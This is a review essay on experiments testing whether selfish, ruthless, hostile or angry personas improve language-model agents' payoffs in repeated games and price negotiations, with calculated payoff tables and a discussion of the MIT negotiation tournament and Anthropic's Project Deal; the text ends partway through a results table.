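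The mistake is easy to make. The earlier paper ranks the outcomes as if they were rewards, with 10 as the temptation, but counts Option B as cooperation, which is correct only if the numbers are penalties. An experimenter could catch the problem by asking the model, before the first round, which of two outcomes is better for it. Most of the six models in the newer experiment are cheap and fast, and Grok ran with its reasoning mode off. Models that work through the penalties before choosing might make fewer of these errors.

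### Selfish people with a life story

Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, used short biographies as personas. They invented 20 Portuguese characters and had four small open models play each one against GPT-4.1 mini, which had no persona. In each round of Split or Steal, two players who both split get 3 points each, and two who both steal get 1 each. If only one steals, that player gets 5 points and the other gets none. There were 160 games of 15 rounds, and the players exchanged messages before each round.

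Both sides split in roughly 74% of rounds. One player stole from the other in fewer than 11% of rounds, so the characters must have split in between 74% and 85%.

The five self-interested characters include a pragmatist who does whatever is advantageous and a car salesman who is friendly but always thinking of his own pocket. They also mostly split, but they stole more than the kind and dutiful characters did, and their partner was slightly more likely to steal from them. The most exploitative group was the two characters that Leon and colleagues call analytical, who are not described as selfish in their biographies. One is a detached woman who analyzes before she acts, and the other is a young man who loves risk.

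The grouping makes it hard to isolate greed. Leon and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 sort the characters by the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, and the self-interested group consists of characters low in agreeableness. It includes a mechanic who distrusts smooth talkers because he has been cheated, and a cynic who thinks people are nice only when they want something. These two are more suspicious than greedy, and a suspicious person may keep splitting with a partner who has given no cause for alarm. The principled group, one of the two most cooperative, includes a student who "trains to win" and always wants to be ahead.

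The players' choices depended heavily on the model. Phi-4 and Ministral 3 split in every round of most games, whichever character they were playing. The two Gemma models varied their play more, so any persona effect would show up mostly in their games. The partner may also have encouraged splitting. Its prompt asked for natural conversation and gave it no policy for choosing, and it usually split. Ministral also tended to announce its choice at the end of its message, so the partner could respond before either had moved.

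A biography leaves the model more to infer than the one-line "You are selfish" does. A car salesman who thinks of his own earnings at work could still be decent to someone he has been chatting with for ten rounds. These results fit the pattern in GPT-3.5, where the persona's effect was largest when the description directly implied a choice.

### Habits and strategies

If a persona changes how often a model cooperates, it affects the model's choices, not just the wording of its messages. But the cooperation rate alone isn't enough to tell which rule the model is following. A model that defects in half the rounds may be punishing its partner, alternating, or choosing at random. A player maximizing its own payoff would do these things only against particular opponents.

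Han and colleagues measured how a player's choice depended on the previous round. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 24 percentage points more likely to cooperate if its partner had just cooperated, and 29 points more likely if it had just cooperated itself. Qwen's choice depended almost entirely on its own last move. It was 75 points more likely to cooperate after cooperating, and about 10 points less likely after its partner had. In 60% of its games, Qwen chose the same option in all ten rounds. The persona seems to have set a habit that Qwen then kept up, largely regardless of what the other player did.

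There would be stronger evidence that a selfish persona made a model play for money if the model cooperated less with a partner who never retaliated than with one who did. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 showed this pattern. A higher defection rate alone is weak evidence of success, even in a game where defecting always earns more in the current round. Across Han and colleagues' games, a player's score had almost no correlation with its own cooperation rate (−0.02) but a very strong correlation with its partner's (0.92).

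## What constant defection earns in repeated games

If a player's score depends mostly on how often its partner cooperates, defection raises the score only when the partner keeps cooperating anyway. In Phelps and Russell's prisoner's dilemma, each of the four partners follows a fixed rule, so it is easy to work out how much defection earns. The table shows what several simple strategies would earn over six rounds. These figures are calculated from the payoffs Phelps and Russell state ($7, $5, $3 and $0), and are not results they report.

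| Strategy | Constant defector | Constant cooperator | Tit-for-tat, opens with cooperation | Tit-for-tat, opens with defection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | $18 | $42 | $22 | $18 | $25.00 |
| Always cooperate | $0 | $30 | $30 | $25 | $21.25 |
| Tit-for-tat | $15 | $30 | $30 | $21 | $24.00 |
| Best response to each partner | $18 | $42 | $32 | $27 | $29.75 |

Constant defection earns $7 in the first round and $3 in each of the other five against the tit-for-tat partner that opens with cooperation. Against the one that opens with defection, a cooperator earns nothing in the first round and $5 in each later round. The best response to this partner is to cooperate through round five and defect in round six, which earns $27.

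Constant defection earns less than constant cooperation against the two partners that reciprocate, by $8 and $7. It earns more against the two that never react, by $12 against the constant cooperator and $18 against the constant defector. Its average across the four partners is therefore higher, but a different mix of partners could reverse the ranking.

### Other partners and longer games

Suppose reciprocating partners become more common, while the two kinds of tit-for-tat stay equally frequent and the remaining partners stay evenly split between constant cooperators and constant defectors. A constant defector averages $20 against reciprocators and $30 against the rest, while a constant cooperator averages $27.50 against reciprocators and $15 against the rest. The two earn the same when two thirds of the partners reciprocate, and above that share the cooperator earns more.

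With the original four partners, constant defection earns more than constant cooperation however long the game lasts. Over *n* rounds, defection averages 4*n* + 1 dollars and cooperation 3.75*n* − 1.25. But tit-for-tat, which earns less than constant defection over six rounds, earns slightly more over 20 ($81.75 against $81).

The number of rounds matters much more against a single partner that reciprocates. Against tit-for-tat that opens with cooperation, constant defection earns $2 more than constant cooperation in a one-round game. Over two rounds they tie at $10, and in each further round constant defection earns $2 less than constant cooperation. Over 100 rounds, constant defection earns $304 and constant cooperation earns $500.

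The result also depends on the payoff for mutual defection, which Phelps and Russell report inconsistently. They state it as $3, but give it as $0 in the player instructions in their sample transcript. At $0, constant defection would average only $12.25 over the four partners, while constant cooperation would still average $21.25.

Phelps and Russell recorded a score for every game. Their example record shows a score of 30 for a cooperative persona that cooperated six times with the constant cooperator, which matches the table. But they analyze only how often each group cooperated, so the paper doesn't show whether the ruthless personas earned more than the control group. The data they released should be enough to find out.

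The difference in earnings was probably small, according to a rough estimate that assumes each player cooperates at random, at its group's average rate, whatever its partner does. With the stated payoffs, a competitive persona that cooperates 34% of the time would average about $23.20, and a control player that cooperates 56% of the time would average about $22.30. If mutual defection pays $0 instead, the competitive persona would earn less, about $16.40 against $18.50. The estimate ignores how the control players adjusted to their partners, so even the direction of the difference is uncertain.

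### Two selfish players

A person who writes a selfish prompt often doesn't know what prompt the other side has. *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) tested the possible pairings by having two copies of the same model play ten rounds, each described in one word as cooperative or selfish. The tests used four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and five languages. Scores are penalties, so lower is better. The standard version uses the same penalties as Han and colleagues' game: 6 each for mutual defection, 2 each for mutual cooperation, and, when only one player defects, 0 for the defector and 10 for the other player.

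In mixed pairs, the selfish player exploited the cooperative one, which received the higher penalty. When both players were selfish, both received high penalties, which varied little between games. Buscemi and colleagues' main chart of total penalties combines three versions of the game, but the possible range for the standard version can be calculated. If the personas always did what their descriptions suggest, a selfish player would finish with a penalty of 0 against a cooperative partner, who would finish with 100. Two selfish players would get 60 each, and two cooperative players 20 each.

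With those totals, the people who write the prompts also face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better with a selfish persona whatever the other side writes, but if both write one, each gets a penalty of 60 instead of the 20 they would get if both wrote cooperative ones. This holds only if the cooperative persona keeps cooperating after a defection. Against one that plays tit-for-tat, a constant defector finishes with a penalty of 54 and a constant cooperator with 20.

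Buscemi and colleagues also had the models play a coordination game in which each player prefers a different option and both get nothing unless they choose the same one. If they match, the player who prefers that option gets a reward of 10 points and the other gets 7. With selfish personas, the players matched far less often and earned little. A player who cares only about points should give way to a stubborn partner, because 7 is better than 0, and two such players could take turns and average 8.5. A selfish persona that keeps insisting on its own favorite is acting out selfishness but lowering its own score.

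Earnings are also unclear in the Split or Steal experiment, because Leon and colleagues report the outcomes of rounds but not each persona's total points. A successful steal earns 2 points more than splitting, but one later round of mutual stealing cancels that gain. The self-interested characters had more successful steals and more rounds of mutual stealing than the kind and dutiful ones, so they may or may not have earned more overall.

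### Axelrod's tournaments

Researchers have known since around 1980 that success in the repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on the field of opponents. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs for the game and had every program play every other. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament of 14 entries and then a second of 63, whose entrants knew the earlier results. According to a review, *Evolutionary games on graphs*, many of the new programs would have done substantially better than tit-for-tat in the first tournament. Axelrod thought tit-for-tat won because it was simple, never defected first, retaliated, forgave, and didn't try to outscore its opponent. It cannot outscore an opponent, since it defects only after the opponent has, so it wins tournaments by earning a lot in many matches.

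In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the tournament 25,000 times with the surviving programs. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repetitions, and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The field suited them because the entries cooperated in 75% of their moves on average. Several programs overtook tit-for-tat when Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random, and it finished outside the top 16 when they enlarged the field to 272 strategies.

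### Strategies that models write when told to be aggressive

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) held a similar tournament for strategies written by language models. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each, and turned them into programs. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds and used Axelrod's payoffs of 5 for a lone defector, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. Because the model writes a complete plan in advance, the experiment tests whether an aggressive instruction leads to a good plan. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models.

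Both studies also simulated competition between the instructions. Each population has 12 players, each assigned one of the three instructions, and a player draws a random strategy of its type for every match. After everyone has played everyone else, the simulation copies one player, favoring those with higher scores, and the copy replaces a random player. This continues until all 12 have the same instruction. If the instruction made no difference to earnings, the aggressive instruction would take over in a third of runs that start with four players of each type, and in two thirds of runs that start with eight aggressive players.

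The payoffs in the table are points per round, averaged with equal weight across aggressive, cooperative and neutral opponents. All results are for the standard prompt, without random errors.

| Model | Aggressive strategies | Cooperative strategies | Aggression takes over from 4 of 12 | Aggression takes over from 8 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2.05 | 2.51 | 14% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.47 | 2.46 | 4% | 36% |
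| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.58 | 2.62 | 2% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.24 | 2.41 | 2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.26 | 2.80 | 14% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.06 | 2.32 | 2% | 22% |

The aggressive strategies earned less for every model. The neutral instruction is the closest to a baseline, and neutral strategies earned 2.51 for ChatGPT-4o and 2.48 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The aggressive instruction reduced those earnings by 18% and 41%, respectively.

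GPT-5.4 Mini lost the most because its aggressive strategies defected almost all the time. They earned 1.08 per round against cooperative strategies, which earned 3.00 against each other. That 1.08 is close to the 1.004 per round that an always-defecting program would earn against tit-for-tat over 1,000 rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies earned the most and were the least aggressive, cooperating in 63% of rounds with cooperative opponents.

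Both studies also tried a prompt that had the model criticize and rewrite its strategy, and another that disguised the game as a story, such as a trade negotiation. In all 18 combinations of model and prompt style, aggressive strategies earned less against cooperative opponents than cooperative strategies did.

Aggression could still beat the opponent. When ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies met its cooperative ones, they won by 2.09 to 1.55. But they would have earned more by cooperating, since two cooperative strategies earned 3.00 each. Against aggressive opponents, this model's aggressive strategies earned more than its cooperative ones, 1.81 compared with 1.55. That helps explain why aggression took over about as often as chance would predict when it started with eight of the 12 players.

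In all 12 of Zúñiga Bolívar's combinations, aggression took over an initially balanced population more often when random errors had a 10% chance of reversing each move. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the standard prompt, the takeover rate rose from 2% to 24%, and the highest rate for any combination was 40%. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors hide aggression, because the other player can't tell whether a defection was deliberate and so has less reason to retaliate.

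An aggressive instruction had little chance of raising a model's score in these tournaments. Willis and colleagues observed that most cooperative and neutral strategies broadly followed tit-for-tat. No strategy can average more than about 3 points per round against tit-for-tat over 1,000 rounds, and the cooperative strategies already earned almost exactly that against each other. A field with many unconditional cooperators would have better tested whether the models could write a strategy that finds and exploits them.

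### Groups too large for retaliation

Selfish play is safer in a large group than in a two-player game, because retaliation falls on everyone rather than just the player who defected. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write selfish and collective strategies for group games. In one of these games, each player keeps a point or contributes it, and the game doubles the contributions and shares them equally among all players. A contributor gets back half a point from their own point in a group of four, but about 0.03 points in a group of 64. Players see how many others contributed in the previous round, but not who.

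The simulation had 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of users who earned more. In this game, 60% of users ended up with the selfish instruction when groups had four members, and 89% when groups had 64. The selfish instruction also spread further in larger groups in the other two games, one involving a shared resource and the other a collective risk.

Those users did not earn much. On a scale from the lowest possible total earnings (0%) to the highest (100%), earnings in the contribution game reached 65% with groups of four and 4% with groups of 64. A selfish strategy can spread because it earns more than its neighbors, even as it pushes everyone's earnings toward the minimum.

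### Habitual and opportunistic defectors

"Ruthless" could describe a player that defects out of habit, or one that exploits partners who allow it and cooperates with partners who don't. The second kind of player has to find out which kind of partner it has, and in Phelps and Russell's game it can do this in two or three rounds.

The opportunist defects in round one. If the partner cooperated in that round, the opportunist cooperates in round two and watches for retaliation. If the partner doesn't retaliate, it is a constant cooperator, and the opportunist defects from then on. If it retaliates, it is playing tit-for-tat, so the opportunist cooperates until the last round and then defects. If the partner defected in round one, the opportunist cooperates in rounds two and three. A tit-for-tat partner will cooperate in round three, and the opportunist then cooperates until the last round. A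 constant defector will defect again in round three, and the opportunist then defects for the rest of the game.

| Player | Constant defector | Constant cooperator | Tit-for-tat, opens with cooperation | Tit-for-tat, opens with defection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual defector | $18 | $42 | $22 | $18 | $25.00 |
| Opportunist | $12 | $40 | $29 | $25 | $26.50 |

With the four partners equally likely, no player that has to discover its partner's type can average more than $26.50. The habitual defector gets 94% of that without any strategy. In this game, a persona that only made a model defect every time would therefore earn almost as much as one that made it maximize effectively. Over 20 rounds, the opportunist averages $96.50 and the habitual defector $81, so a longer game distinguishes them much better.

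Knight and colleagues found that the best programs in the field of 272 strategies cooperated with other strong programs and appeared to exploit weaker ones. The winner cooperated in 76% of its moves. Its designers had trained it with an evolutionary algorithm rather than giving it a persona.

Language models moved partway toward this when they criticized and rewrote their aggressive strategies. The average payoff rose from 2.05 to 2.47 for ChatGPT-4o, which Willis and colleagues attribute to more cooperation, and from 1.58 to about 2.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the cooperative strategies that the models rewrote in the same way still earned more, at 2.84 and 2.90 respectively.

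Willis and colleagues also noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies often compared their own running total with the opponent's, while ChatGPT-4o's did not. If the only goal is to earn points, that comparison is useful only for predicting what the opponent will do next. If Claude's aggressive strategies defected to stay ahead, that may partly explain why they earned less than ChatGPT-4o's.

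## How hostile bargainers lose deals

A player in the prisoner's dilemma can't leave, and constant defection earned at least $18 against every partner in Phelps and Russell's study. In a price negotiation, either side can walk away, and then neither gains anything. A ruthless persona can lose a deal by driving the other side away or by refusing a profitable offer. Both lower the chance of a deal in the earnings formula, so the persona has to earn more from the deals it does close to make up the loss.

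### Warmth, dominance and deals in the MIT tournament

The largest body of evidence comes from the MIT tournament, held in February 2025. Vaccaro and colleagues recruited 278 people through LinkedIn, university mailing lists and negotiation courses, and about three in ten said they had considerable or extensive negotiating experience. Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, then submitted a prompt for a preliminary round about a used table. After seeing how their agents had done, they could revise their prompts for the final.

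In the final, agents negotiated over the used chair, a rental contract (as landlord or tenant) and a job offer (as recruiter or candidate). The rental and job negotiations each covered several issues, and each side had private instructions listing the points for each outcome, up to a total of 3,500. The two sides ranked the issues differently, so both could gain by conceding on the issues they cared less about. Entrants did not know these scenarios in advance and had to write prompts that would work in any role. Most prompts therefore describe a general way of negotiating, which makes them a fair test of personas.

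MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports over 180,000 negotiations in the version of the study published in the scientific journal *PNAS*. An early draft gave about 120,000, close to the 115,836 in the final round alone. The preliminary round had another 64,262.

The judges rewarded agents for the value they claimed for themselves, the value they created jointly with the other side, the impression they left, and their speed. An entrant who cared only about money was therefore pursuing only part of what the judges rewarded. But the researchers recorded earnings separately and estimated how earnings varied with the warmth and dominance of the prompt.

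The table compares a prompt that scores 90 on one scale with one that scores 10, holding the other scale fixed. Each difference is the published coefficient multiplied by 80. "No clear effect" means the estimate was not statistically significant.

| Negotiation | Average earnings | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, completed deals | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
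| Table | $37 | +$10 | −$10 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Chair | $28 | +$5 | No clear effect | +$5 | +$6 |
| Employment contract | 1,634 points | +178 | −53 | No clear effect | +45 |
| Rental contract | 1,900 points | +362 | −143 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Warm agents earned more in all four negotiations because they closed more deals. In the chair negotiation, the deal rate rose from roughly 60% to 75% as warmth increased from 10 to 90. When warm agents did reach a deal, they usually earned less from it than cold agents did. Dominant agents earned more per completed deal in two of the four negotiations, and in the chair negotiation this was enough to raise their overall earnings.

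Dominance had no clear effect on the deal rate in any of the four. Walsh writes that aggressive agents were more likely to end in an impasse. This is true of agents that were both cold and dominant, but the regressions link the impasses to coldness. A ruthless persona usually has both traits. On these estimates, it loses deals because it is cold, and its dominance does no harm and sometimes increases its earnings.

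These effects are small compared with the differences between agents, most of which came from something other than warmth or dominance. Average earnings from selling the chair ranged from $9.80 for the worst agent to $49.13 for the best, while moving either the warmth or the dominance score from 10 to 90 is worth about $5.

Warmth also helped the other side, even more than it helped the agent. In the chair negotiation, an agent with a warmth score of 90 earned about $5 more than one with a score of 10, while its opponents earned about $7 more. In the rental contract, the gains were about 360 points for the agent and 520 for its opponents. A selfish player should still choose warmth because its own earnings go up, though a competitive player who wants to finish ahead might not.

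The ratings agents gave after negotiating offer little evidence that they took offence at cold opponents. Each agent filled in a questionnaire about how the negotiation had gone, and the average for the chair negotiations was about 5. Across all chair negotiations, the same 80-point rise in warmth added about 0.4 to the opponent's rating, but among completed deals it added less than 0.02. The agents seem to have rated the negotiation mostly by whether it produced a deal, and very little by how kind the other agent was. Warm agents may have closed more deals partly because they conceded more, which would also explain why they earned less per deal.

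These results are correlations, because entrants wrote their own prompts and nobody assigned warmth or dominance at random. The tournament also had no unprompted agent as a baseline. It can therefore show that cold agents did worse than warm ones, but not that a ruthless prompt made GPT-4o-mini do worse than it would have with no persona.

### The Art of the Deal and Therapist 2.0

According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from "The Art of the Deal", a Trump-inspired agent, which reached so few deals that it struggled to claim value.

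In a transcript from Vaccaro and colleagues, this agent is selling the chair and opens at $150. The buyer offers $125, which is $5 more than a similar chair costs at the store. The agent demands $140. When the buyer drops to $120, the agent calls the offer "laughable" and repeats its demand. The buyer then leaves to shop at the store.

At $125 the seller would have gained $85, and at $140 it would have gained $100. If $125 was the best offer it would get, holding out for $140 made sense only if there was at least an 85% chance that the buyer would pay. The chance was unlikely to be that high when the buyer could get the same thing for $120. The price alone was reason enough for the buyer to leave, whether or not it was offended. The seller had also told the buyer twice that the store would give it only $40 for the chair, which a tough negotiator would normally keep secret.

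"Therapist 2.0" also opened at $150. Its prompt, like the ruthless one, calls for an extreme first offer. But it came down to $135, $130, $128 and finally $126 with a cushion, while asking the buyer about the chair at the store and plans for the living room. It gained $86, less the cost of the cushion. MIT Sloan reports that this agent was good at both reaching deals and claiming value across the tournament.

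The two prompts differ in strategy as well as warmth. Therapist 2.0 is told to compare each offer with its fallback and take any deal that beats it, even an unfair one. The Art of the Deal has no such rule. Its prompt begins with a quotation in which Trump says he sometimes settles for less than he wanted, but the first of its nine principles is never to settle, and another is to double down when cornered. An agent that follows those principles will refuse profitable offers even if it is polite. A fairer test of coldness would add the fallback rule to the Art of the Deal prompt and run it again.

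A warm persona with little dominance made a deal, but at a low price. "Mr. Nice Guy", which scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance, opened at $100 and sold the chair for $80, gaining $40. The buyer's alternative was a similar chair at the store for $120, so the seller could probably have got a higher price.

The most telling comparison may be with the "Loser" persona, which was told only to negotiate as badly as possible. As a seller, it asked for $200, refused to lower the price, and mentioned that the store would pay only $40, and the buyer left. GPT-4o-mini did nearly the same things when told to be ruthless.

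These are single transcripts, chosen to illustrate the prompts. The chair regression predicts average earnings of about $25 for prompts with the same scores as The Art of the Deal, and about $30 for those with the same scores as Therapist 2.0. The predicted gap is wider for the rental contract, at roughly 1,620 points against 2,050. The researchers also tested for an interaction between warmth and dominance and found no clear sign of one in overall earnings, so warmth doesn't seem to cancel the benefit of dominance.

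The overall winner, "NegoMate", owed its success to preparation rather than a ruthless character. Its prompt had it work out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before it made an offer. It earned the most points in the contract negotiations and still left the second-best impression on its opponents. One of the top agents for claiming value also owed its success to something other than ruthlessness, in its case exploiting a weakness that AI counterparts have and people mostly don't.

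### Bargainers that keep making offers but don't accept

Keluskar and colleagues ran the controlled comparison that the tournament lacks. They took 50 negotiations over consumer products from an existing benchmark and ran each condition 100 times. The model played both buyer and seller, and each side could propose a price, accept the other's price, or end the talks. Both sides received the low-agreeableness prompt.

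| Model | Baseline | Low-agreeableness prompt | Neutral paraphrase | High-agreeableness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 1% | 16% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 0% | 7% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0% | 10% | 60% |

The figures are the share of negotiations that ended in agreement. The paper elsewhere gives Claude's baseline as 40%, but this doesn't change the conclusion. A fourth model, Grok-3, never reached agreement in any condition, so its deal rate can't show whether the persona mattered.

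The low-agreeableness prompt prevented almost every deal. The paper doesn't report earnings, but no price could have made up for the lost deals, because the buyer and seller had the same persona and a higher price would only have moved money from one to the other. If an impasse pays nothing and the average deal has the same surplus to divide in both conditions, a hostile pair of GPT-4o bargainers earned about one thirty-seventh as much as a baseline pair.

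The neutral paraphrase did less damage, but it still accounts for 58% of the drop in GPT-4o's deal rate, 61% of DeepSeek's and 68% of Claude's. By this measure, the hostile vocabulary accounts for less than half of the effect. This is a little surprising, because the paraphrase also leaves out the selfishness. But it still tells the model to be skeptical of consensus, which may make it slow to agree, and agreeing is the only way to make money in this game.

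The models may have treated the persona as an order to refuse offers, because it includes the words "very uncooperative" and accepting an offer is cooperative. The bargainers that were explicitly told never to accept show how models behave under such an order.

Models given the hostile persona behaved differently from models simply ordered never to accept. GPT-4o moved off its opening offer in 90% of negotiations with the persona, close to its baseline of 95%, but in 63% with the order. With the persona, it haggled for about as long as usual (3.3 rounds compared with 3.2) and then failed to close the deal. Claude moved in 36% of negotiations with the persona and in none with the order, because it then ended the talks at the first turn. DeepSeek moved less with the persona than with the order.

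Keluskar and colleagues conclude that agreeableness affects the final decision to accept. This is plausible for GPT-4o, but it can't be confirmed from their logs. A seller who comes down from $50 to $49 counts as having made a concession. If both sides moved only a dollar or two, they may never have made an offer worth accepting, and the deals would have failed because the concessions were too small. We would need to know how good the refused offers were to tell which explanation is right.

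A hostile persona can apparently ruin a model's earnings without making its language very hostile. With the same prompt, GPT-4o used no hostile language in the programming task described below, and a sample of its bargaining is mild. The seller praises a remote control and asks $50, the buyer says that this is "quite steep", and a reader would expect them to reach a deal.

### The same prompt in a programming team

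The low-agreeableness prompt changed the models' tone just as sharply when they had to write software, but it mostly didn't harm the work. Keluskar and colleagues put three agents with the same persona on a team to build a small game. In the baseline, disagreements made up 2% of what Claude's agents said to each other and almost none of what GPT-4o's or Grok-3's said. With the persona, the share was between 45% and 51% for all three models. One Claude agent called a teammate an "incompetent fool" and then asked it to fix the code.

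A judge model counted how many milestones each team completed.

| Model | Programming, baseline | Programming, hostile | Research, baseline | Research, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.9 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 5.8 |
| Grok-3 | 14.4 | 10.9 | 17.0 | 11.8 |

In programming, only Grok-3's drop was statistically significant. In the research task, where five agents had to come up with a research idea through discussion, three of the four models did much worse.

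The paper's explanation is that code has to satisfy the rules of the programming language however unpleasant the conversation was, whereas a research idea depends on the conversation itself. A simpler difference between coding and bargaining is that a programmer who insults a colleague can still write code that counts, while a seller earns nothing until someone accepts a price.

The programming result is weaker than it looks, however. GPT-4o completed 13% fewer milestones and DeepSeek 18% fewer, and the experiment's five tasks are too few to rule out a real loss of that size. The judge also rated code quality from 1 to 5 and found no significant decline, but GPT-4o's baseline code had already received the lowest possible score every time, so its score could not fall. Still, the fall in bargaining, from 37% to 1%, was far larger than the declines in programming.

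### Angry buyers

In those experiments both bargainers were hostile. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) gave the buyer and the seller separate emotions, so an angry buyer could meet a happy seller. Each side was neutral, angry, fearful, sad, surprised or happy. Regardless of emotion, the buyer's goal was to pay as little as possible and the seller's was to charge as much as possible. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 350 real products ranging from groceries to real estate.

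| Buyer | Deals closed | Average discount in a deal | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.39% | 0% | 6.1 |
| Fearful | 3.52% | 17.4% | 13.9 |
| Sad | 6.35% | 10.0% | 11.8 |
| Surprised | 13.09% | 8.0% | 12.7 |
| Neutral | 15.33% | 8.6% | 10.6 |
| Happy | 28.91% | 10.1% | 13.6 |

The deal rates look low partly because half of the negotiations were impossible by design. In that half, the buyer's budget was only 80% of the seller's cost, so any deal would have required one of them to break a limit. In the other half, the buyer's budget was 20% above the retail price. A pair that made every possible deal and no impossible ones would have closed 50%. Even if all the angry buyers' deals came from the possible half, they closed fewer than one in a hundred of the negotiations in it.

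If a buyer who fails to reach a deal can still pay the retail price elsewhere, the average saving per negotiation is roughly the deal rate multiplied by the average discount. This is 2.9% of the retail price for happy buyers, 1.3% for neutral ones, 0.6% for fearful ones and zero for angry ones. Fearful buyers got the best discounts in the table but saved less than half as much as neutral buyers because they so rarely reached a deal.

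Angry buyers are the clearest case of a persona giving up gains that were on offer. They lost deals by rejecting sellers, not because sellers lost patience with them. Luca and colleagues had the buyer accept, reject or continue after each offer, and in 87% of cases the angry buyer ended by rejecting the seller, usually while the price was still coming down. Sellers' prices fell almost three times as fast per round for angry buyers as for happy ones, though some of that may be because the angry buyers' talks were so short, if sellers make their largest concessions early.

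Hostile bargainers can also lose deals by driving the other side away, as angry sellers did. A seller in this set-up cannot close the deal or end the talks, so if its anger loses a sale, the buyer must have refused. Angry sellers made deals in 5.95% of negotiations, about half the overall average of 11%, and surprised sellers made the most, at 17.98%. Driving buyers away reduced the deal rate, but much less than refusing to buy did.

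Anger is different from greed, and the anger prompt has a flaw. The instruction is to respond firmly, resist requests for discounts and reinforce value, which is advice for a seller. A buyer that followed it literally would argue against its own discount. Luca and colleagues also ran a version that named the emotion without this instruction, and they report consistent results, so the word "anger" seems to be enough to stop a model from buying. The happy persona was instructed to be cooperative while aiming for strong margins, which sounds much like Therapist 2.0.

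All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models might be better at staying in character while still identifying offers worth taking.

### When refusing is good bargaining

A low deal rate isn't always a sign of bad bargaining. The Bayesian agents in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* came out ahead despite frequent rejections. In half of the negotiations that Luca and colleagues ran, an angry buyer was right to refuse every offer.

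A bargainer loses a deal when talks end without agreement even though a profitable price was available. A rejected proposal doesn't by itself lose the deal, because the bargainer can make a better one and may have learned something about the other side's limits. Refusing an offer makes sense only if the bargainer can expect to do better by continuing, after allowing for the chance that the other side leaves.

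A bargainer who refuses strategically should therefore turn down poor offers and take good ones. With the low-agreeableness prompt, each of the three models with a usable baseline failed to reach a deal in at least 99 of its 100 negotiations. It is hard to believe that none of those offered a worthwhile price, since agreeable versions of GPT-4o and Claude accepted terms in most of the same negotiations. Agreeable bargainers may accept some bad deals, though, and Keluskar and colleagues don't say how many of the negotiations had room for a good one. The result for the neutral paraphrase is more ambiguous, because a bargainer that agrees 16% of the time instead of 37% could be selective or just stubborn.

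An experimenter could easily test this directly by making a series of final offers, some better than the model's fallback and some worse, and recording which ones the model accepted with and without the persona. With the persona, the model would be bargaining well if it rejected only the worse offers, but needlessly losing money if it also rejected the better ones.

Refusing a good offer can also benefit a bargainer if it builds a reputation that leads future partners to offer more. None of these bargainers could gain this way. Vaccaro and colleagues studied only one-off negotiations, so a stubborn agent in their tournament started afresh with each opponent. They name repeated negotiation as an open question.

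The value of holding out also depends on the other side's alternatives. Curhan, one of the tournament's organizers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating. The Art of the Deal lost its sale at $140 to a store that charged $120. If the store had charged $200, accepting the same demand would have saved the buyer $60, and the buyer might have accepted it despite the insults.

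## Whether aggressive instructions improve the price of a completed deal

A hostile bargainer that loses half its deals could still earn more overall if the other half closed at much better prices. The MIT tournament gives some reason to expect this, because dominant agents earned more per completed deal in two of its four negotiations. Anthropic's Project Deal offers a test with real goods and money.

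### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long classifieds market for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Each employee had a budget of $100, which the company paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes, and Anthropic used the interview to set up that employee's agent. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting the employees.

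Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. Every agent in two of them used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, and the other two mixed Opus with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and the employees learned which one after they filled in a survey. In that market, agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. The four markets produced 782 deals in total, with a median price of $12 and a mean of about $20.

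Some participants wanted a gentle agent. One said he would be trading with coworkers and didn't want them to think of him as a haggler. By contrast, another participant asked his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark who had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared those participants with everyone else.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of aggressive instructions | p-value | Rough 95% range |
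|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | 0.43 | −8 to +18 points |
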